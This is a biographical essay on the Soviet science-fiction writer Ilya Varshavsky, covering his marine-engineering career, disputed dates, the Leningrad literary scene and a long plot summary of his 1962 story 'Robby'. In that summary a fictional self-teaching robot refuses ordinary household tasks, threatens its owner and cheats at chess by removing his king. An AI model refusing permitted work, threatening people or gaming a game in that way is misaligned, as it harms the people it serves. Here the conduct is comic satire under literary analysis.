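# Ilya Varshavsky: from Marine Engineer to Leningrad Science-Fiction Writer

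## Who was Varshavsky, and what did he do before he wrote fiction?

Ilya Iosifovich Varshavsky was a Soviet science-fiction writer from Leningrad, now St Petersburg, who spent most of his working life as an engineer. He was born in Kiev, trained at a maritime college, served as a ship's mechanic in the merchant fleet and, after the Second World War, designed diesel engines. His first stories appeared in 1962, when he was in his fifties. They were short and satirical, and many were about robots and thinking machines. He also led a workshop for young science-fiction writers in Leningrad, which was later taken over by Boris Strugatsky, one of the two brothers who dominated Soviet science fiction.

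According to EBSCO's *Ilya Varshavsky*, a short entry in a library reference database, his best-known works were dystopian tales about an imaginary country called Donomaga. The entry suggests that he was one of the few Soviet authors to write a dystopia. It bases this on the American writer Isaac Asimov's observation that most Soviet authors kept to the near future and to societies much like the one their government promoted. Asimov was an outsider who knew the genre largely through translations.

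### Fantastika, the Thaw and cybernetics

Russians call this kind of writing *fantastika*, a word that covers science fiction, fantasy and related imaginative writing, which English-language publishers tend to treat as separate genres. The tradition is older than the Soviet state. Russian translations of H. G. Wells began to appear in 1899, according to the SF Encyclopedia, and Russian authors soon wrote similar fiction. The poet Valery Bryusov described domed cities, ecological catastrophe and a totalitarian state in works of 1904 and 1907. Alexander Bogdanov set a socialist utopia on Mars in 1908.

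Under Stalin the range of Soviet science fiction narrowed. By the late 1940s critics favoured fiction of the "near target", meaning stories about inventions that Soviet engineers might plausibly build within a few years. Ivan Yefremov, a palaeontologist who became a leader of the genre's revival, wanted more in a 1954 collection. SF Encyclopedia's *Yefremov, Ivan* quotes him as saying that the task was "to speak of scientific achievements yet to come as realities" and so to bring readers to the outposts of science. His programme was still solemn, since it expected fiction to explore ideas ahead of research, and it suited stories about starships better than comic stories about machines that misbehave.

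Stalin died in March 1953, and over the following years the authorities relaxed censorship and the official dogmas that had governed whole sciences. During this period, called the Thaw, which lasted into the 1960s, censors still read every book before it went to press, but they allowed subjects and tones that would have ended a career in 1950. The first satellite in 1957 and Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961 also gave magazines and publishers a reason to want stories about the future.

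Cybernetics was one of the sciences that gained official acceptance during the Thaw. It is the study of control and communication in machines and living things, including how a thermostat, a gun-aiming device or a nervous system uses information about the result of one action to correct the next. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948. Soviet ideologists attacked it in the early 1950s, and a philosophical dictionary of 1954 called it a "reactionary pseudoscience". They objected partly to its American origin and partly to Wiener's use of the same mathematics to describe people and machines, because Soviet philosophers held that thought and society obeyed laws of their own.

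Meanwhile, military engineers were building computers and needed the theory. In 1955 the country's main philosophical journal printed a defence of cybernetics by two mathematicians and a military computer specialist. Wiener's book came out in Russian in 1958, and a year later the Academy of Sciences set up a council to promote the subject. According to a history of computing from computer-museum.ru (2014), Siberian scientists of the 1960s and 1970s played an outstanding part in developing and popularising cybernetics. So a writer who offered an editor a story about a thinking machine in 1962 had picked a new, fashionable and officially welcome subject that would have been dangerous ten years earlier.

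### Kiev, and the dispute over his dates

The fullest account of Ilya Varshavsky's life before he wrote fiction is one paragraph in a biography of his son Viktor, a computer engineer. V. I. Levin (2014) published the biography, *В.И. Варшавский*, in a Russian journal of education, and based it mainly on the recollections of relatives, friends and colleagues. Levin had known Viktor since 1973 but gives no sign of having known Ilya. He thanks two people for unpublished memoirs, one of whom, V. Smolensky, apparently married Viktor's daughter. The couple met in the late 1980s, long after Ilya's death, so whatever Smolensky knew about him came from the family.

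Families tend to remember jobs and marriages better than dates, and one anecdote in the article has a date that cannot be right. Levin describes a discussion about immortality on the television programme *Three Steps over the Horizon*, with the elder Varshavsky as host. Viktor argued that nobody should try to solve the problem of death, and asked the other guests to imagine the same person running their department for a hundred years. The discussion never aired because the remark sounded political. Levin places this at the end of the Brezhnev era, but Brezhnev ruled until November 1982, and by Levin's own dates the host had been dead for eight years by then. The story may well be true of the early 1970s.

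One other narrative of his early life, Margins' *Ilja Warszawski*, is an unsigned paragraph on a reading app. It names no sources and is much weaker evidence than Levin's account, but it covers two episodes that Levin leaves out.

Reference works disagree on the years of Varshavsky's birth and death. *Ilya Varshavsky*, a page in the bibliographic database literarybibliography.eu, lists his birth as 14 December 1908 in Kiev and his death as 4 July 1974 in Leningrad. Levin gives 1909–1974, also with Kiev as his birthplace, and EBSCO gives 1909–1973. None of them cites a document that would settle the matter, such as a birth register, a Writers' Union file or a gravestone.

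The year of death is easier to settle. Levin and the database both give 1974, and Levin was in touch with Varshavsky's son around then, meeting him in Leningrad in 1973 and at a symposium in Riga in 1974. Only EBSCO gives 1973, without further detail.

Varshavsky's birth date is harder to establish, but 14 December 1908 is more likely than a date in 1909. If he was born that day, he was 65 when he died on 4 July 1974, and someone may have subtracted 65 from 1974 to get 1909. This is a guess, but it would reconcile Levin with the database. Russia's old calendar, which ran thirteen days behind the western one until 1918, does not explain the difference, because 14 December 1908 stays in 1908 whichever way one converts it. Margins gives his age at first publication in 1962 as 52, which fits a birth in 1909 but not 1908, unless the figure is his age when he wrote the story a year earlier.

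His father, Iosif Varshavsky, was also an engineer. Levin is the only source for his life. Iosif trained in Zurich because Swiss universities admitted Jews without restriction, while the tsarist government had imposed quotas on Jewish students since 1887. He was a superb draughtsman, which proved useful after the Second World War. People had burned the drawings of Leningrad's heating network in their stoves during the siege, and Iosif took on many of the commissions for restoring it. He ended his career teaching at a military artillery academy in the city. Levin writes that the academy dismissed him the day after a jubilee celebration at which he had thanked the assembled cadets and mentioned his national origin in passing. That story may have become neater through retelling. The Zurich training is easier to believe, since many Jewish families in the Russian Empire sent their children abroad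 to study.

### The college and the merchant fleet

According to Margins, Varshavsky tried to become an actor before he went to sea, but it gives no place, date or theatre. Levin doesn't mention it. There is little to support the claim except that it would be an odd thing to invent.

In both accounts, he then attended a college in Leningrad. Margins calls it the "Leningrad Naval School", which suggests the navy. But Levin uses the Russian term for schools that train merchant seamen, and both sources say he later worked in the merchant fleet, so "naval" is probably a loose translation.

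Levin also calls the college the Higher Maritime College named after S. O. Makarov, an admiral and pioneer of icebreaking. This name is almost certainly an anachronism. Varshavsky would have studied there in the late 1920s or at the very start of the 1930s, but Leningrad's Makarov school acquired the admiral's name only after the Second World War. It took its lasting form in 1954, when the authorities merged two maritime schools. In the 1920s the city trained merchant officers at a maritime *tekhnikum*, a technical college below university rank. Levin, or a relative, most likely used the later, familiar name. If so, "higher" may also be wrong, and Varshavsky may have gone to sea with a practical diploma and no degree.

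He then sailed for a long time, in Levin's phrase, as a *sudovoi mekhanik*. The term literally means "ship's mechanic", but in the Russian merchant fleet a mechanic is an officer, what an English-speaking crew would call a marine engineer. He stands watches in the engine room and is responsible for all the machinery there, including the main engine, the generators, the boilers, and the fuel and cooling systems. On watch he monitors temperatures and pressures and listens for a bearing or valve that is starting to fail. In port he opens the engine up, draws the pistons, replaces worn rings and checks clearances. A ship at sea cannot call for help or send out for parts, so much of the work is improvising with whatever is on board.

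Levin names no ships, routes or ranks, and it is unclear when Varshavsky's sea service began or ended. His marriage is easier to date. In the early 1930s he met Luella Krasnoshchekova in Leningrad, when she was engaged to the well-known writer Lev Kassil. She left Kassil for Varshavsky, they married in 1932, and their son Viktor was born in February 1933. Levin is the only source for the courtship and the year of the wedding, but Viktor's birth date makes the year plausible.

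Luella's father, Alexander Krasnoshchekov, was a revolutionary who had spent fifteen years as an emigrant in the United States, where she was born. He later headed the government of the Far Eastern Republic, a short-lived state between Soviet Russia and the Pacific, and then served as a deputy finance commissar. He had sent Luella ahead to Russia as a small girl, and she spent ten years in the home of Lilya and Osip Brik, the couple at the centre of the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky's circle. In 1937 the Soviet authorities arrested Krasnoshchekov and shot him. After such an arrest, a relative could lose the clearance that Soviet seamen needed for foreign voyages, although Levin doesn't mention this happening to Varshavsky.

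Varshavsky may be the "engineer V." of those years who is mentioned in *From Two to Five*, Korney Chukovsky's book on the speech and thinking of small children. The book describes how the engineer's four-year-old son drew a little man with an extra pair of arms and legs beside him and explained that these were spare parts. According to Levin, who cites Varshavsky's own testimony, the boy was Viktor and the episode appeared in a prewar edition. Viktor turned four in 1937, which fits that dating. If the identification is right, people who knew Varshavsky were already calling him an engineer while he still belonged to the fleet.

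### Altai and the diesel factory

The war years are the least documented part of Varshavsky's life. According to Margins, he spent them as an evacuee in the "Altai Mountains", in southern Siberia, and then returned to Leningrad. Levin goes straight from Varshavsky's time in the merchant fleet to his factory work, in a sentence that seems to put his departure from the fleet after the war.

The life of Varshavsky's son Viktor gives some support to the Siberian episode. Viktor was evacuated from Leningrad to Barnaul, the capital of the Altai region, and stayed there until 1949. Barnaul is on the plain, well north of the mountains, so "Altai Mountains" seems to be a mistake for the region as a whole. Viktor was eight, and children that age normally travelled with relatives or a school, so his evacuation is strong evidence of the family's connection with Altai but doesn't prove that his father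 was there. Varshavsky may have gone with his family, or joined them for part of the war while nominally keeping his post in the fleet. Either would fit Levin's wording.

After the war he worked as a design engineer at Russkiy Dizel ("Russian Diesel"), a Leningrad factory that had grown out of the Nobel family's engine works. Only Levin names the plant. Margins mentions only engineering work "in various engagements", which is consistent with Levin's account and may mean he had other employers too.

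A diesel engine ignites its fuel without spark plugs. The piston compresses air in the cylinder until it is hot enough to ignite fuel, a pump sprays the fuel in, and the burning gas drives the piston back. The designer must make this happen millions of times without any part cracking, seizing or shaking loose. He calculates the forces on each part and the heat it must carry away, chooses its shape and material, and draws it so exactly that a workshop can make it and a mechanic can later remove it. When something breaks as the prototype runs on the test bed, he revises the drawing.

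Some of the factory's engines went to sea. The CIA's *A Brief Description and Characteristics of the Diesels Abroad Ocean Going Vessels*, a declassified report on the engines of Soviet ships, includes a two-stroke engine from Russkiy Dizel. A two-stroke engine fires in each cylinder once per turn of the crankshaft, rather than every second turn as a four-stroke does, and this suits a large, slow engine coupled to a propeller. The report also gives an idea of how detailed such designers' work was. In one engine, the receiver, a long chamber that holds air for the cylinders, has a safety valve at each end and is bolted to all the columns of the frame, so it also stiffens the whole engine along its length.

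Varshavsky was a natural recruit for such a plant because, as a ship's mechanic, he had spent years working with machinery that other people had designed. Levin does not record which engines he worked on at the factory, or in what years. Levin writes that Varshavsky became interested in literature while working there.

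## How did an engineer in his fifties become a published writer?

Levin does not explain why Varshavsky, a diesel designer, took up fiction or why he started so late. Two websites give explanations involving his son. According to Margins, Varshavsky "turned to writing when losing a bet to his son". According to notes by Larque Press, a small publisher, on a 1967 issue of the magazine *International Science Fiction*, Varshavsky criticised his son for wasting time on science fiction, and his son challenged him to write some himself.

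### The bet and the challenge

The two versions differ on who won. If the son dared his father to write a story, Varshavsky won as soon as he wrote one. In the Margins version he had already lost, presumably over something else, and writing was the forfeit. Both versions could have come from a single Russian sentence, because the verb *sporit'* can mean either to argue or to bet. Whoever wrote the Margins paragraph seems to have been working between languages, since it uses the Polish spelling of his name, Warszawski, and has a story winning "a price" instead of a prize.

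Neither site cites a source or attributes the story to Varshavsky, and Larque Press hedges it with "Purportedly". The story can therefore be traced only to two web pages that appeared decades after his death. He may well have told it himself in an interview or preface, since it is the kind of answer a humorist might give when asked how he began.

Levin's article about the son, Viktor, omits the story that he talked his father into a new career, which is some reason to doubt it. The story would have fitted perfectly, since much of one section consists of examples of Viktor's wit. When he received a badge inscribed "Inventor of the USSR", for instance, he announced that he had apparently invented the USSR. Levin also had unpublished memoirs from the family to draw on. But short articles often leave out good stories, and Levin reports that Viktor preferred science fiction to every other genre,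 which makes some exchange of this kind believable. If it took place shortly before 1962, the son being scolded was already a research engineer in his late twenties.

Margins gives Varshavsky's age at his debut in 1962 as 52, but whether this is right depends on his disputed year of birth. The date of birth in literarybibliography.eu is 14 December 1908, which would make him already 53 when 1962 began. If he was born on the same day in 1909, he was 52 until 13 December 1962. Subtracting 1909 from 1962 gives 53, so whoever first gave his age as 52 probably knew that his birthday fell late in the year or counted from 1961.

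### His wife's friends and his son's machines

Varshavsky kept writing after his first story, so a dare doesn't fully explain his career. His wife knew writers and his son worked on thinking machines, advantages that few factory engineers had.

Luella remained in touch all her life with people she had met during her childhood with the Briks. Besides Mayakovsky and Chukovsky, they included Lilya Brik's sister, the French novelist Elsa Triolet, and Triolet's husband, the poet Louis Aragon. Levin writes that Varshavsky entered the literary circles of Leningrad and Moscow through his wife, and that he knew Chukovsky and the Briks. There is no reason to doubt this account, which probably comes from the family; Luella herself talked readily to literary historians in her old age.

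It is much less clear that these people helped him into print. Levin does not credit any of them with reading a manuscript or recommending him to an editor. The timing also makes their help less likely. The couple married in 1932, and "Robby" came out thirty years later, when Osip Brik had been dead for seventeen years. Levin places Varshavsky's interest in literature after the war, when he was at Russkiy Dizel, not in the 1930s, when he first met these writers. At most, knowing people who wrote for a living had made writing seem an ordinary occupation. That would make it easier to try at fifty, but it does not explain why he didn't try at thirty.

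Viktor's work fits the dates better. He graduated in 1956 as a specialist in instruments for controlling gunfire, and spent the next four years at a closed research institute of the shipbuilding ministry. Part of his job there was to build threshold elements and circuits made from them. A threshold element has several inputs, each either on (1) or off (0), and each input has a weight. The element adds up the weights of the inputs that are on and switches on itself if the total reaches a set level. In symbols, with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a threshold T, the output is 1 when

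w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ T

and 0 otherwise. With three inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 2, the element takes a majority vote. If the threshold rises to 3, it demands unanimity.

This is also a simple model of a nerve cell, which fires when the signals reaching it are strong enough. Engineers can connect many such elements into a neural network and adjust the weights after each mistake, so that the network learns a task without anyone writing out the rules. In 1960 Viktor moved to the computing centre of the Mathematical Institute's Leningrad branch, where he built and experimented with neural networks. In the early 1960s he also started annual winter schools outside the city for specialists in automata, biology and machine image recognition.

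In the two years before Varshavsky's first story, "Robby", appeared, his son Viktor was building machines that learn, like the one in the story. Viktor's work is the most likely source of the subject, if only because father and son were both engineers and must have talked about it. However, neither Levin nor the two websites with the story about the dare make this connection, and Varshavsky could have found everything he needed in Soviet magazines, which were full of cybernetics by then. Viktor's work also explains why Varshavsky chose to write about robots better than it explains why he wanted to write at all.

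### "Robby"

Margins calls "Robby" Varshavsky's first published work and dates it to 1962. The book blog Small House of Everything (2020) and the copyright line of Tsveta Peeva's Bulgarian translation (Varna, 1980) give the same year. None of the three sources gives the magazine or the month. The English title comes from *Path into the unknown* (Delacorte Press, 1968), an anthology of eight Soviet stories. The plot summary below follows Peeva's translation.

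The narrator is celebrating his fiftieth birthday. After many toasts to his merits, Strekozov, the head of the radio-electronics laboratory, announces that its youngest member will now greet him. Something scratches at the door and a robot walks in. Strekozov explains that Robby is a self-teaching automaton, which works out its own program as conditions change instead of following one prepared in advance. He knows more than a thousand words and keeps learning more, reads print, understands speech and recharges himself from the mains. Colleagues have spent every evening for a year building him as a present. In charming but slightly off wording, Robby says it will give him pleasure if the narrator is happy to accept him into the family. The narrator's mother-in-law objects only that Robby cannot go about the house naked, and promises to sew him a robe.

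The next morning the narrator asks Robby to clean his shoes with the brown polish in the cupboard, then finds him smearing them with the apricot jam that the narrator's wife keeps for special occasions. The narrator admits that he forgot to mention the lower shelf. Robby replies that three Cartesian coordinates can fix a body's position in space, and that the error in them should not exceed the body's size. He goes on to angular coordinates and their permissible errors in thousandths of a radian. When the narrator forbids him to speak of the subject again, Robby follows him around all day, explaining in gestures how to convert between coordinate systems.

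Robby is right that the instruction was bad, because it didn't distinguish between jars of polish and jam a few inches apart in the same cupboard. Varshavsky had spent years making drawings for workshops, where a dimension without a tolerance is useless and the machinist is entitled to complain. The joke is that Robby expects the same precision in instructions for polishing shoes, but misses what any child would notice, that jam is not polish.

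Then the narrator's wife asks Robby to cut a cake into three. He refuses because one divided by three is a recurring decimal, which nobody can calculate exactly. The narrator explains that Robby only needs to divide a circle into three equal arcs and cut along the radii. Robby answers that he would first need the circumference, which involves the irrational number pi, so the task amounts to squaring the circle, a famous impossible problem. "Perfectly true," says the mother-in-law, who remembers it from school, where all the girls were in love with the mathematics teacher.

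The facts Robby cites are correct but irrelevant to the cake. The decimal 0.333… never ends because of how people write numbers, but a third of a cake is still an exact amount. Dividing a circle doesn't require pi either, since a schoolchild can set a compass to the radius, step it around the circle six times and use every second mark. Robby has matched the words of the request to theorems he knows, with no sense of which are relevant. When the narrator offers to show him in the kitchen, he refuses to take lessons from a creature that thinks so slowly, then switches off his hearing.

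In the longest episode, the narrator tells Robby a joke about two commercial travellers who meet on a steamer. One says he is going to Odessa. The other objects that he says so to make people think he is not going to Odessa, when he really is, so why is he lying? Freud analysed this old Jewish joke in 1905, with Cracow in place of Odessa. Robby asks to hear the initial conditions again and, after a long pause, finds the problem absurd, since a man who is going to Odessa and says so is not lying. He asks whether every absurdity is funny and whether there is an algorithm for finding the ones that are. That night he shakes the narrator awake to ask whether the joke reduces to A saying that x equals y, and B saying that x does not equal y, because y equals x. When the narrator begs him for God's sake to let him sleep, Robby says, "There is no God," and goes back to his corner.

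The next day Robby has composed his own joke. A customer asks a price, the seller tells him one rouble, and the customer accuses him of naming the true price so that people will think it is something else. Nobody laughs. Robby insists that they must, then orders them to, and starts laughing frantically himself. The narrator's wife leaves the table in tears, blaming her husband's stupid jokes for upsetting the poor robot, and her mother follows in silence. Once Robby is alone with the narrator, he reacts to the word "stupid" by shouting synonyms for it at full volume through his loudspeaker. The narrator giggles timidly to calm him. The next day the narrator's blood pressure is so high that the doctor keeps him in bed.

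Robby's formula fails because it leaves out the people making the statements. The Odessa joke works because the second traveller thinks the first is such a habitual liar that the truth from him must be a trick. An equation between x and y can't express what one man believes about another's intentions. Robby's version copies the joke's pattern, but customers have no particular reason to expect a seller to bluff by quoting the real price.

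In summer, while his family is away, the narrator has his hair cropped because of the heat. When he comes home and asks for food, Robby inspects him and refuses, because he does not match the stored image of the owner and the food belongs to the owner. The narrator points to his voice, but Robby objects that a voice can come from a tape recorder. When the narrator protests that hundreds of other signs identify him, Robby replies in the language of a Soviet philosophy primer that external images are an objective reality independent of our consciousness. Robby then threatens him with another string of synonyms, this time for violence, and the narrator stays at a friend's flat for three weeks until his wife returns, by which time his hair has grown.

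This scene is the closest the story comes to Viktor's field. Robby behaves like a badly designed recogniser, insisting that the whole picture match, much like a threshold element that fires only when all its inputs agree. When the narrator protests about the hundreds of other signs, this is in effect an argument for a lower threshold, at which one changed feature would not outweigh all the rest. Nothing shows that Varshavsky took the idea from his son, but anyone working on image recognition in 1962 would have known the problem.

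By the end Robby has settled in. He watches television in the evenings and tinkers with his own circuits. He has learned French from a dictionary and reads piles of crime novels, but when the family asks him to translate them, he says there is nothing interesting in them. He seems to have concluded by logical analysis that the surest way to win at chess is to cheat. He removes the narrator's king from the board mid-game and claims it was mated on the third move. He studies classic poets for hours in search of a bad rhyme, and the house shakes with his laughter when he finds one. The narrator would give him away but for common decency and the feelings of his mother-in-law, who adores Robby.

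Robby's early mistakes come from reasoning too strictly, but his later habits are human. He becomes like a lazy, conceited relative whom nobody can get rid of. Strekozov promised a machine that would adapt to its surroundings, and Robby has adapted to a family that apologises to him, laughs on command and moves out when he objects to a haircut.

### "Index E-81" and the end of his engineering career

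Varshavsky's second story, "Index E-81", appeared the same year. According to Margins, it won a prize in *Tekhnika–Molodezhi* ("Technology for Youth"), a popular-science monthly that regularly ran science fiction and had serialised Yefremov's novel *Andromeda* in 1957. Margins does not describe the plot. It also does not name the competition or the place he took, so the award may have been anything from first prize to an honourable mention. If the prize is real, it matters more to the history of his career than the bet does, because competitions help editors find unknown writers, and a second success within months would have shown Varshavsky that "Robby" was no fluke.

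The date he left engineering is unknown. Levin covers his move from the diesel factory to professional authorship and the Writers' Union in a single sentence, without a year for either. He probably did not resign after only two magazine stories. A 1961 decree had made it an offence to live without officially recognised work, and in 1964 a Leningrad court used such rules to exile the poet Joseph Brodsky, who was not a member of the Union. An engineer with a secure post had good reason to keep it until the Union admitted him. Soviet men could draw a state pension at sixty, which Varshavsky reached in December 1968 if the earlier birth date is right. He may have written in the evenings until then.

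## What was his place among Leningrad's science-fiction writers?

When "Robby" appeared in 1962, some writers little more than half Varshavsky's age were already well known in Soviet science fiction. One was Boris Strugatsky, who lived in Leningrad and was born in April 1933, seven weeks after Varshavsky's son Viktor. He wrote with his elder brother Arkady, who lived in Moscow, and their first novel had come out in 1959.

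They and Yefremov have overshadowed everyone else from the period. Istvan Csicsery-Ronay, in *Science Fiction and the Thaw*, calls the Thaw's science fiction the work of a large creative community and names ten other writers who belonged to it. Four of them lived in Leningrad: Varshavsky, Gennady Gor, Vadim Shefner and Olga Larionova. Varshavsky was in the second rank, behind the three very famous writers, but historians of the period still include him.

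### Gor, Shefner and the publishers

Gor was a year older than Varshavsky and had been publishing experimental prose since around 1930. He turned to science fiction in the early 1960s, with slow, philosophical stories about time and memory. He also ran a workshop for young writers at the Leningrad office of the publisher Sovetsky Pisatel. The novelist Valery Popov (2017), in *Гротеск стал стержнем литературы*, describes the workshop as a small island of liberality and remembers Gor complaining there that Russian literature was "grey as a siskin" when it ought to be colourful, unexpected, even strange. Popov made his own debut in the same publisher's almanac, *Young Leningrad*.

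Shefner, a poet whose first collection appeared in 1940, wrote fantastic tales closer in manner to Varshavsky's. In "The Modest Genius" (1963), a shy Leningrader invents skates for walking on water, and his wife thinks he is wasting his time. Both men liked to put an extraordinary device into an ordinary flat and show how the family coped with it, but Shefner was gentler and more lyrical, and had no special interest in how the device worked.

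Unlike Gor and Shefner, Varshavsky had no reputation outside science fiction to fall back on if the genre went out of favour, and few places would print his stories. The Soviet Union had no magazine devoted to science fiction, as Miyakaze (2008) explains in *1980年代ロシアSFファンダムの構造と変動*, a Japanese study of Soviet fans. Popular-science magazines published some, and from 1961 so did *Iskatel*, a supplement to a travel magazine. An annual anthology, *Fantastika*, started in 1962, the year of Varshavsky's debut. All of these came from Molodaya Gvardiya, the Moscow publishing house of the Communist youth league. Its science-fiction editors in the 1960s, Sergei Zhemaitis and Bela Klyueva, knew the genre well and backed its new writers, so their approval could do much for a Leningrad author's career.

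### The critics

Evgeny Brandis and Vladimir Dmitrevsky were the best-known critics of fantastika in Leningrad. Brandis was an authority on Jules Verne, and the two men published a book on Yefremov in 1963. They also edited anthologies for the city's own publishing house, which gave local authors an alternative to Moscow. It is unclear how well Varshavsky knew them, but the city had so few specialists in the genre that he almost certainly met them.

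Their views show the limits a satirist had to work within. In 1964 they wrote an article for *Kommunist*, the party's theoretical journal, about the future and its "false prophets", Western authors who expected progress to end in disaster. By that standard, a Soviet writer could describe a miserable future fairly safely if he set it in another society. Varshavsky set his dystopias in an imaginary country, which met this requirement, whatever his reasons were.

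Readers also argued about how much invention a story needed. The critic Rafail Nudelman turned the quarrel into a comic dialogue, *Conversation in a Railway Compartment*, which appeared in English in 1978. A passenger on a top bunk is reading the 1964 *Fantastika* anthology, laughing aloud after every story and announcing one new hypothesis after another to the compartment. His neighbour grumbles that these authors "overinvent". The complaint doesn't really fit "Robby", which contains one invention, the robot, and draws everything else from how he and the family behave. Readers who wanted new hypotheses might have found too little in it.

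Officials became more hostile as the decade went on. In March 1966 the propaganda department of the party's Central Committee circulated a memorandum on serious shortcomings in science-fiction publishing, with the Strugatskys among its main targets. Csicsery-Ronay thinks no other science-fiction boom, in any country, looked so threatening to the people in power.

Reviewers' opinions of Varshavsky's own books are much harder to establish. Levin calls him well known but quotes no reviews. The surviving evidence of his reputation is indirect. The Writers' Union admitted him, he appeared on television, and he was allowed to teach beginners. Soviet institutions did not usually give such opportunities to writers they distrusted, so he was probably in good standing with them. But these opportunities are poor evidence of whether critics thought he wrote well.

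### Joining the Writers' Union

Membership in the Writers' Union, which held its founding congress in 1934, counted as an occupation, so it protected a writer from the kind of charge that had sent Brodsky into exile. The Union's Literary Fund paid members when they were ill and ran holiday homes where they could work. Members could also claim extra living space, a serious privilege in a city of communal flats. Applicants needed published work, normally at least a book, and recommendations from existing members. The local branch then voted, and the leadership had to confirm its decision.

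Levin says that Varshavsky was a member but not when he joined. The best guide is the career of Boris Strugatsky, who dealt with the same Leningrad branch. According to *Arkady and Boris Strugatsky*, a wiki article, Boris joined in 1964 and became a full-time writer in 1966. Sergei Zhuravlev, in the encyclopedia *Krugosvet*, dates his professional career from 1960. For Boris, 1966 is more believable, because he worked as an astronomer and computer engineer at the Pulkovo Observatory outside the city. Zhuravlev also gives 1960 for Arkady, who had no observatory job to leave, and may have applied one date to both brothers.

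The Union admitted Boris five years after his first novel, when he had already published several books. Varshavsky's first collection did not come out until 1964, so he is unlikely to have joined before 1965 unless the branch treated him much more generously. Boris also stayed in his salaried job for about two years after joining, which makes it a little more likely that Varshavsky was also slow to leave engineering.

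### *Three Steps over the Horizon*

According to Levin, Varshavsky was already a well-known writer when he hosted the television programme *Three Steps over the Horizon*. That rules out the first year or two of his career, so the unaired discussion of immortality must date from the later 1960s or early 1970s, about a decade earlier than Levin places it.

People who retold the story later probably moved it to the period when it was funniest. The other guests had all agreed that science would solve the problem of death sooner or later. In 1980, Viktor's remark about the hundred-year head of department would have sounded like a joke about the Kremlin, because Brezhnev was visibly failing and most of his colleagues were in their seventies. In 1970, Brezhnev was 63 and had led the party for six years.

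Viktor had his own reasons to think about professors who never leave. In 1965 he successfully defended a doctoral thesis in Moscow, but the state commission that confirmed higher degrees rejected it. According to Levin, he had strayed into a subject belonging to a group of mathematicians at Moscow State University, whose leaders sat on the commission. He had to write a second thesis, on the collective behaviour of automata, which was approved in 1970. This experience is enough to explain the remark without a hidden reference to Brezhnev, though a nervous television editor could have heard one.

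If the story is true, Varshavsky used the programme to bring working scientists together to argue about a question from science fiction, much as Viktor did at his winter schools. The cancellation means that the discussion was not broadcast live, which gave somebody a chance to stop it. Levin does not mention any consequences for the host.

### The seminar

Varshavsky's most lasting contribution to the Leningrad scene was probably the seminar for young science-fiction writers, although its early history is obscure. It later became so closely identified with Boris Strugatsky that people called it by his name. A presentation by the Kursk State University library describes Strugatsky as its *bessmenny* (never replaced) leader. That may be accurate for the years after he took over, but readers who didn't know the background would assume that the seminar had started with him.

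According to the same presentation, the seminar is attached to the city's writers' organisation, the local successor to the Leningrad branch of the Union. If the seminar was already attached to the branch when Varshavsky ran it, he was almost certainly a Union member by then, since the branch is unlikely to have put an outsider in charge of its beginners. It is unknown whether he proposed the seminar or the branch asked him to run it.

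In a typical Soviet literary seminar, a member read out a story or passed round copies in advance. The others then criticised it, often at length and harshly, and the leader spoke last. Beginners got attentive readers, which was valuable when the alternative was a rejection slip from Moscow, and a recommendation from the leader could help with an editor. There is no reason to think Varshavsky's seminar was much different, but it is not clear who attended or what he told them about their stories.

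The date of the handover is disputed. *Arkady and Boris Strugatsky* puts Boris in charge from 1972, possibly because Varshavsky retired that year, at 63. Other histories date the seminar from 1974. Svyatoslav Loginov, who became one of its best-known members, joined that year, so the seminar was meeting by then but may have started earlier.

There are at least three possible explanations for the two dates. Varshavsky may have stepped down in 1972, perhaps because of his health, and the meetings may have lapsed until Boris revived them two years later. Or Varshavsky's own seminar may have begun in 1972, and somebody later attached that date to his famous successor. Or the handover may have happened in 1972, and 1974 may be a guess based on Varshavsky's death, since people tend to assume that a successor takes over when his predecessor dies. The second explanation is attractive because reference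 works often simplify history this way, but there isn't enough evidence to choose between the three. Boris must have taken over by the end of 1974.

Molodaya Gvardiya forced out the editors Zhemaitis and Klyueva, and from 1974, according to Miyakaze, Yuri Medvedev controlled its science fiction. He surrounded himself with his own faction and treated the Strugatskys and other writers of the 1960s as enemies. Because the publisher had a near-monopoly, books by the authors readers most wanted almost disappeared from the shops, and fans copied the Strugatskys' books on typewriters. Varshavsky had made his whole career under the earlier editors. The beginners who came to the seminar after him had much less chance of being published, so having other writers there take their work seriously mattered more to them than it had to his generation.

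Nikolai Yutanov, a member of Boris's seminar, founded the publishing house Terra Fantastica in the city in 1991. It became the centre of St Petersburg science fiction and published the writers known as the "fourth wave". Miyakaze counts Loginov and another Leningrader, Andrei Stolyarov, among them. Boris deserves most of the credit for training this group, since he worked with them for years. Varshavsky contributed by running the seminar before Boris took it over.

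### Did he influence the Strugatskys?

Levin goes further, writing that Varshavsky influenced many beginning science-fiction writers, "in particular the Strugatsky brothers". As worded, this can't be right, because the brothers were not beginners when Varshavsky started writing science fiction. Zhuravlev dates their first joint story, "From Beyond", to 1958 and says that "Six Matches" and other stories of 1959 and 1960 made them widely known.

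The Strugatsky brothers wrote about robots, Varshavsky's favourite subject, before he did. In their 1958 story "Spontaneous Reflex", a robot that can program itself grows bored with its room, walks out of the laboratory and alarms everyone it meets. Varshavsky's Robby is also self-teaching and also causes trouble for the people who welcomed him. The resemblance is too general to prove borrowing, since many science-fiction writers had already thought of disobedient robots, but if there was any influence here, it was the Strugatskys' on Varshavsky.

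Varshavsky could still have influenced the Strugatskys' later work. Their early novels were about heroic spacemen, whereas *Monday Begins on Saturday* (1965) is a comedy about a research institute for magic, full of laboratory slang and jokes about bogus scientists. Zhuravlev calls it the triumph of their satire and humour. By 1965 Varshavsky had been publishing comic stories about scientists and their machines for three years, and Boris could easily have read them. But Boris did not need a model for the book, whose narrator is a computer programmer, because he had spent years among scientists and computers at Pulkovo. Zhuravlev also finds humour in the brothers' work well before 1965, and he does not mention Varshavsky.

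Varshavsky may also have influenced Boris more personally. Boris was the same age as Varshavsky's son and worked in a related field, and an older colleague's conversation or encouragement can matter a good deal without leaving any trace in a book. Any such influence would have reached Arkady in Moscow mostly at second hand.

Levin, or the relatives whose memories he used, most likely combined two facts, that Varshavsky taught beginners and that Boris Strugatsky took over his seminar. Levin's article doesn't mention the seminar, which is odd in a sentence about young writers whom Varshavsky had influenced. A family story that Varshavsky led the young science-fiction writers before Boris did could easily have become a story that Boris was one of them.

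## What did he publish, and how have his books lasted?

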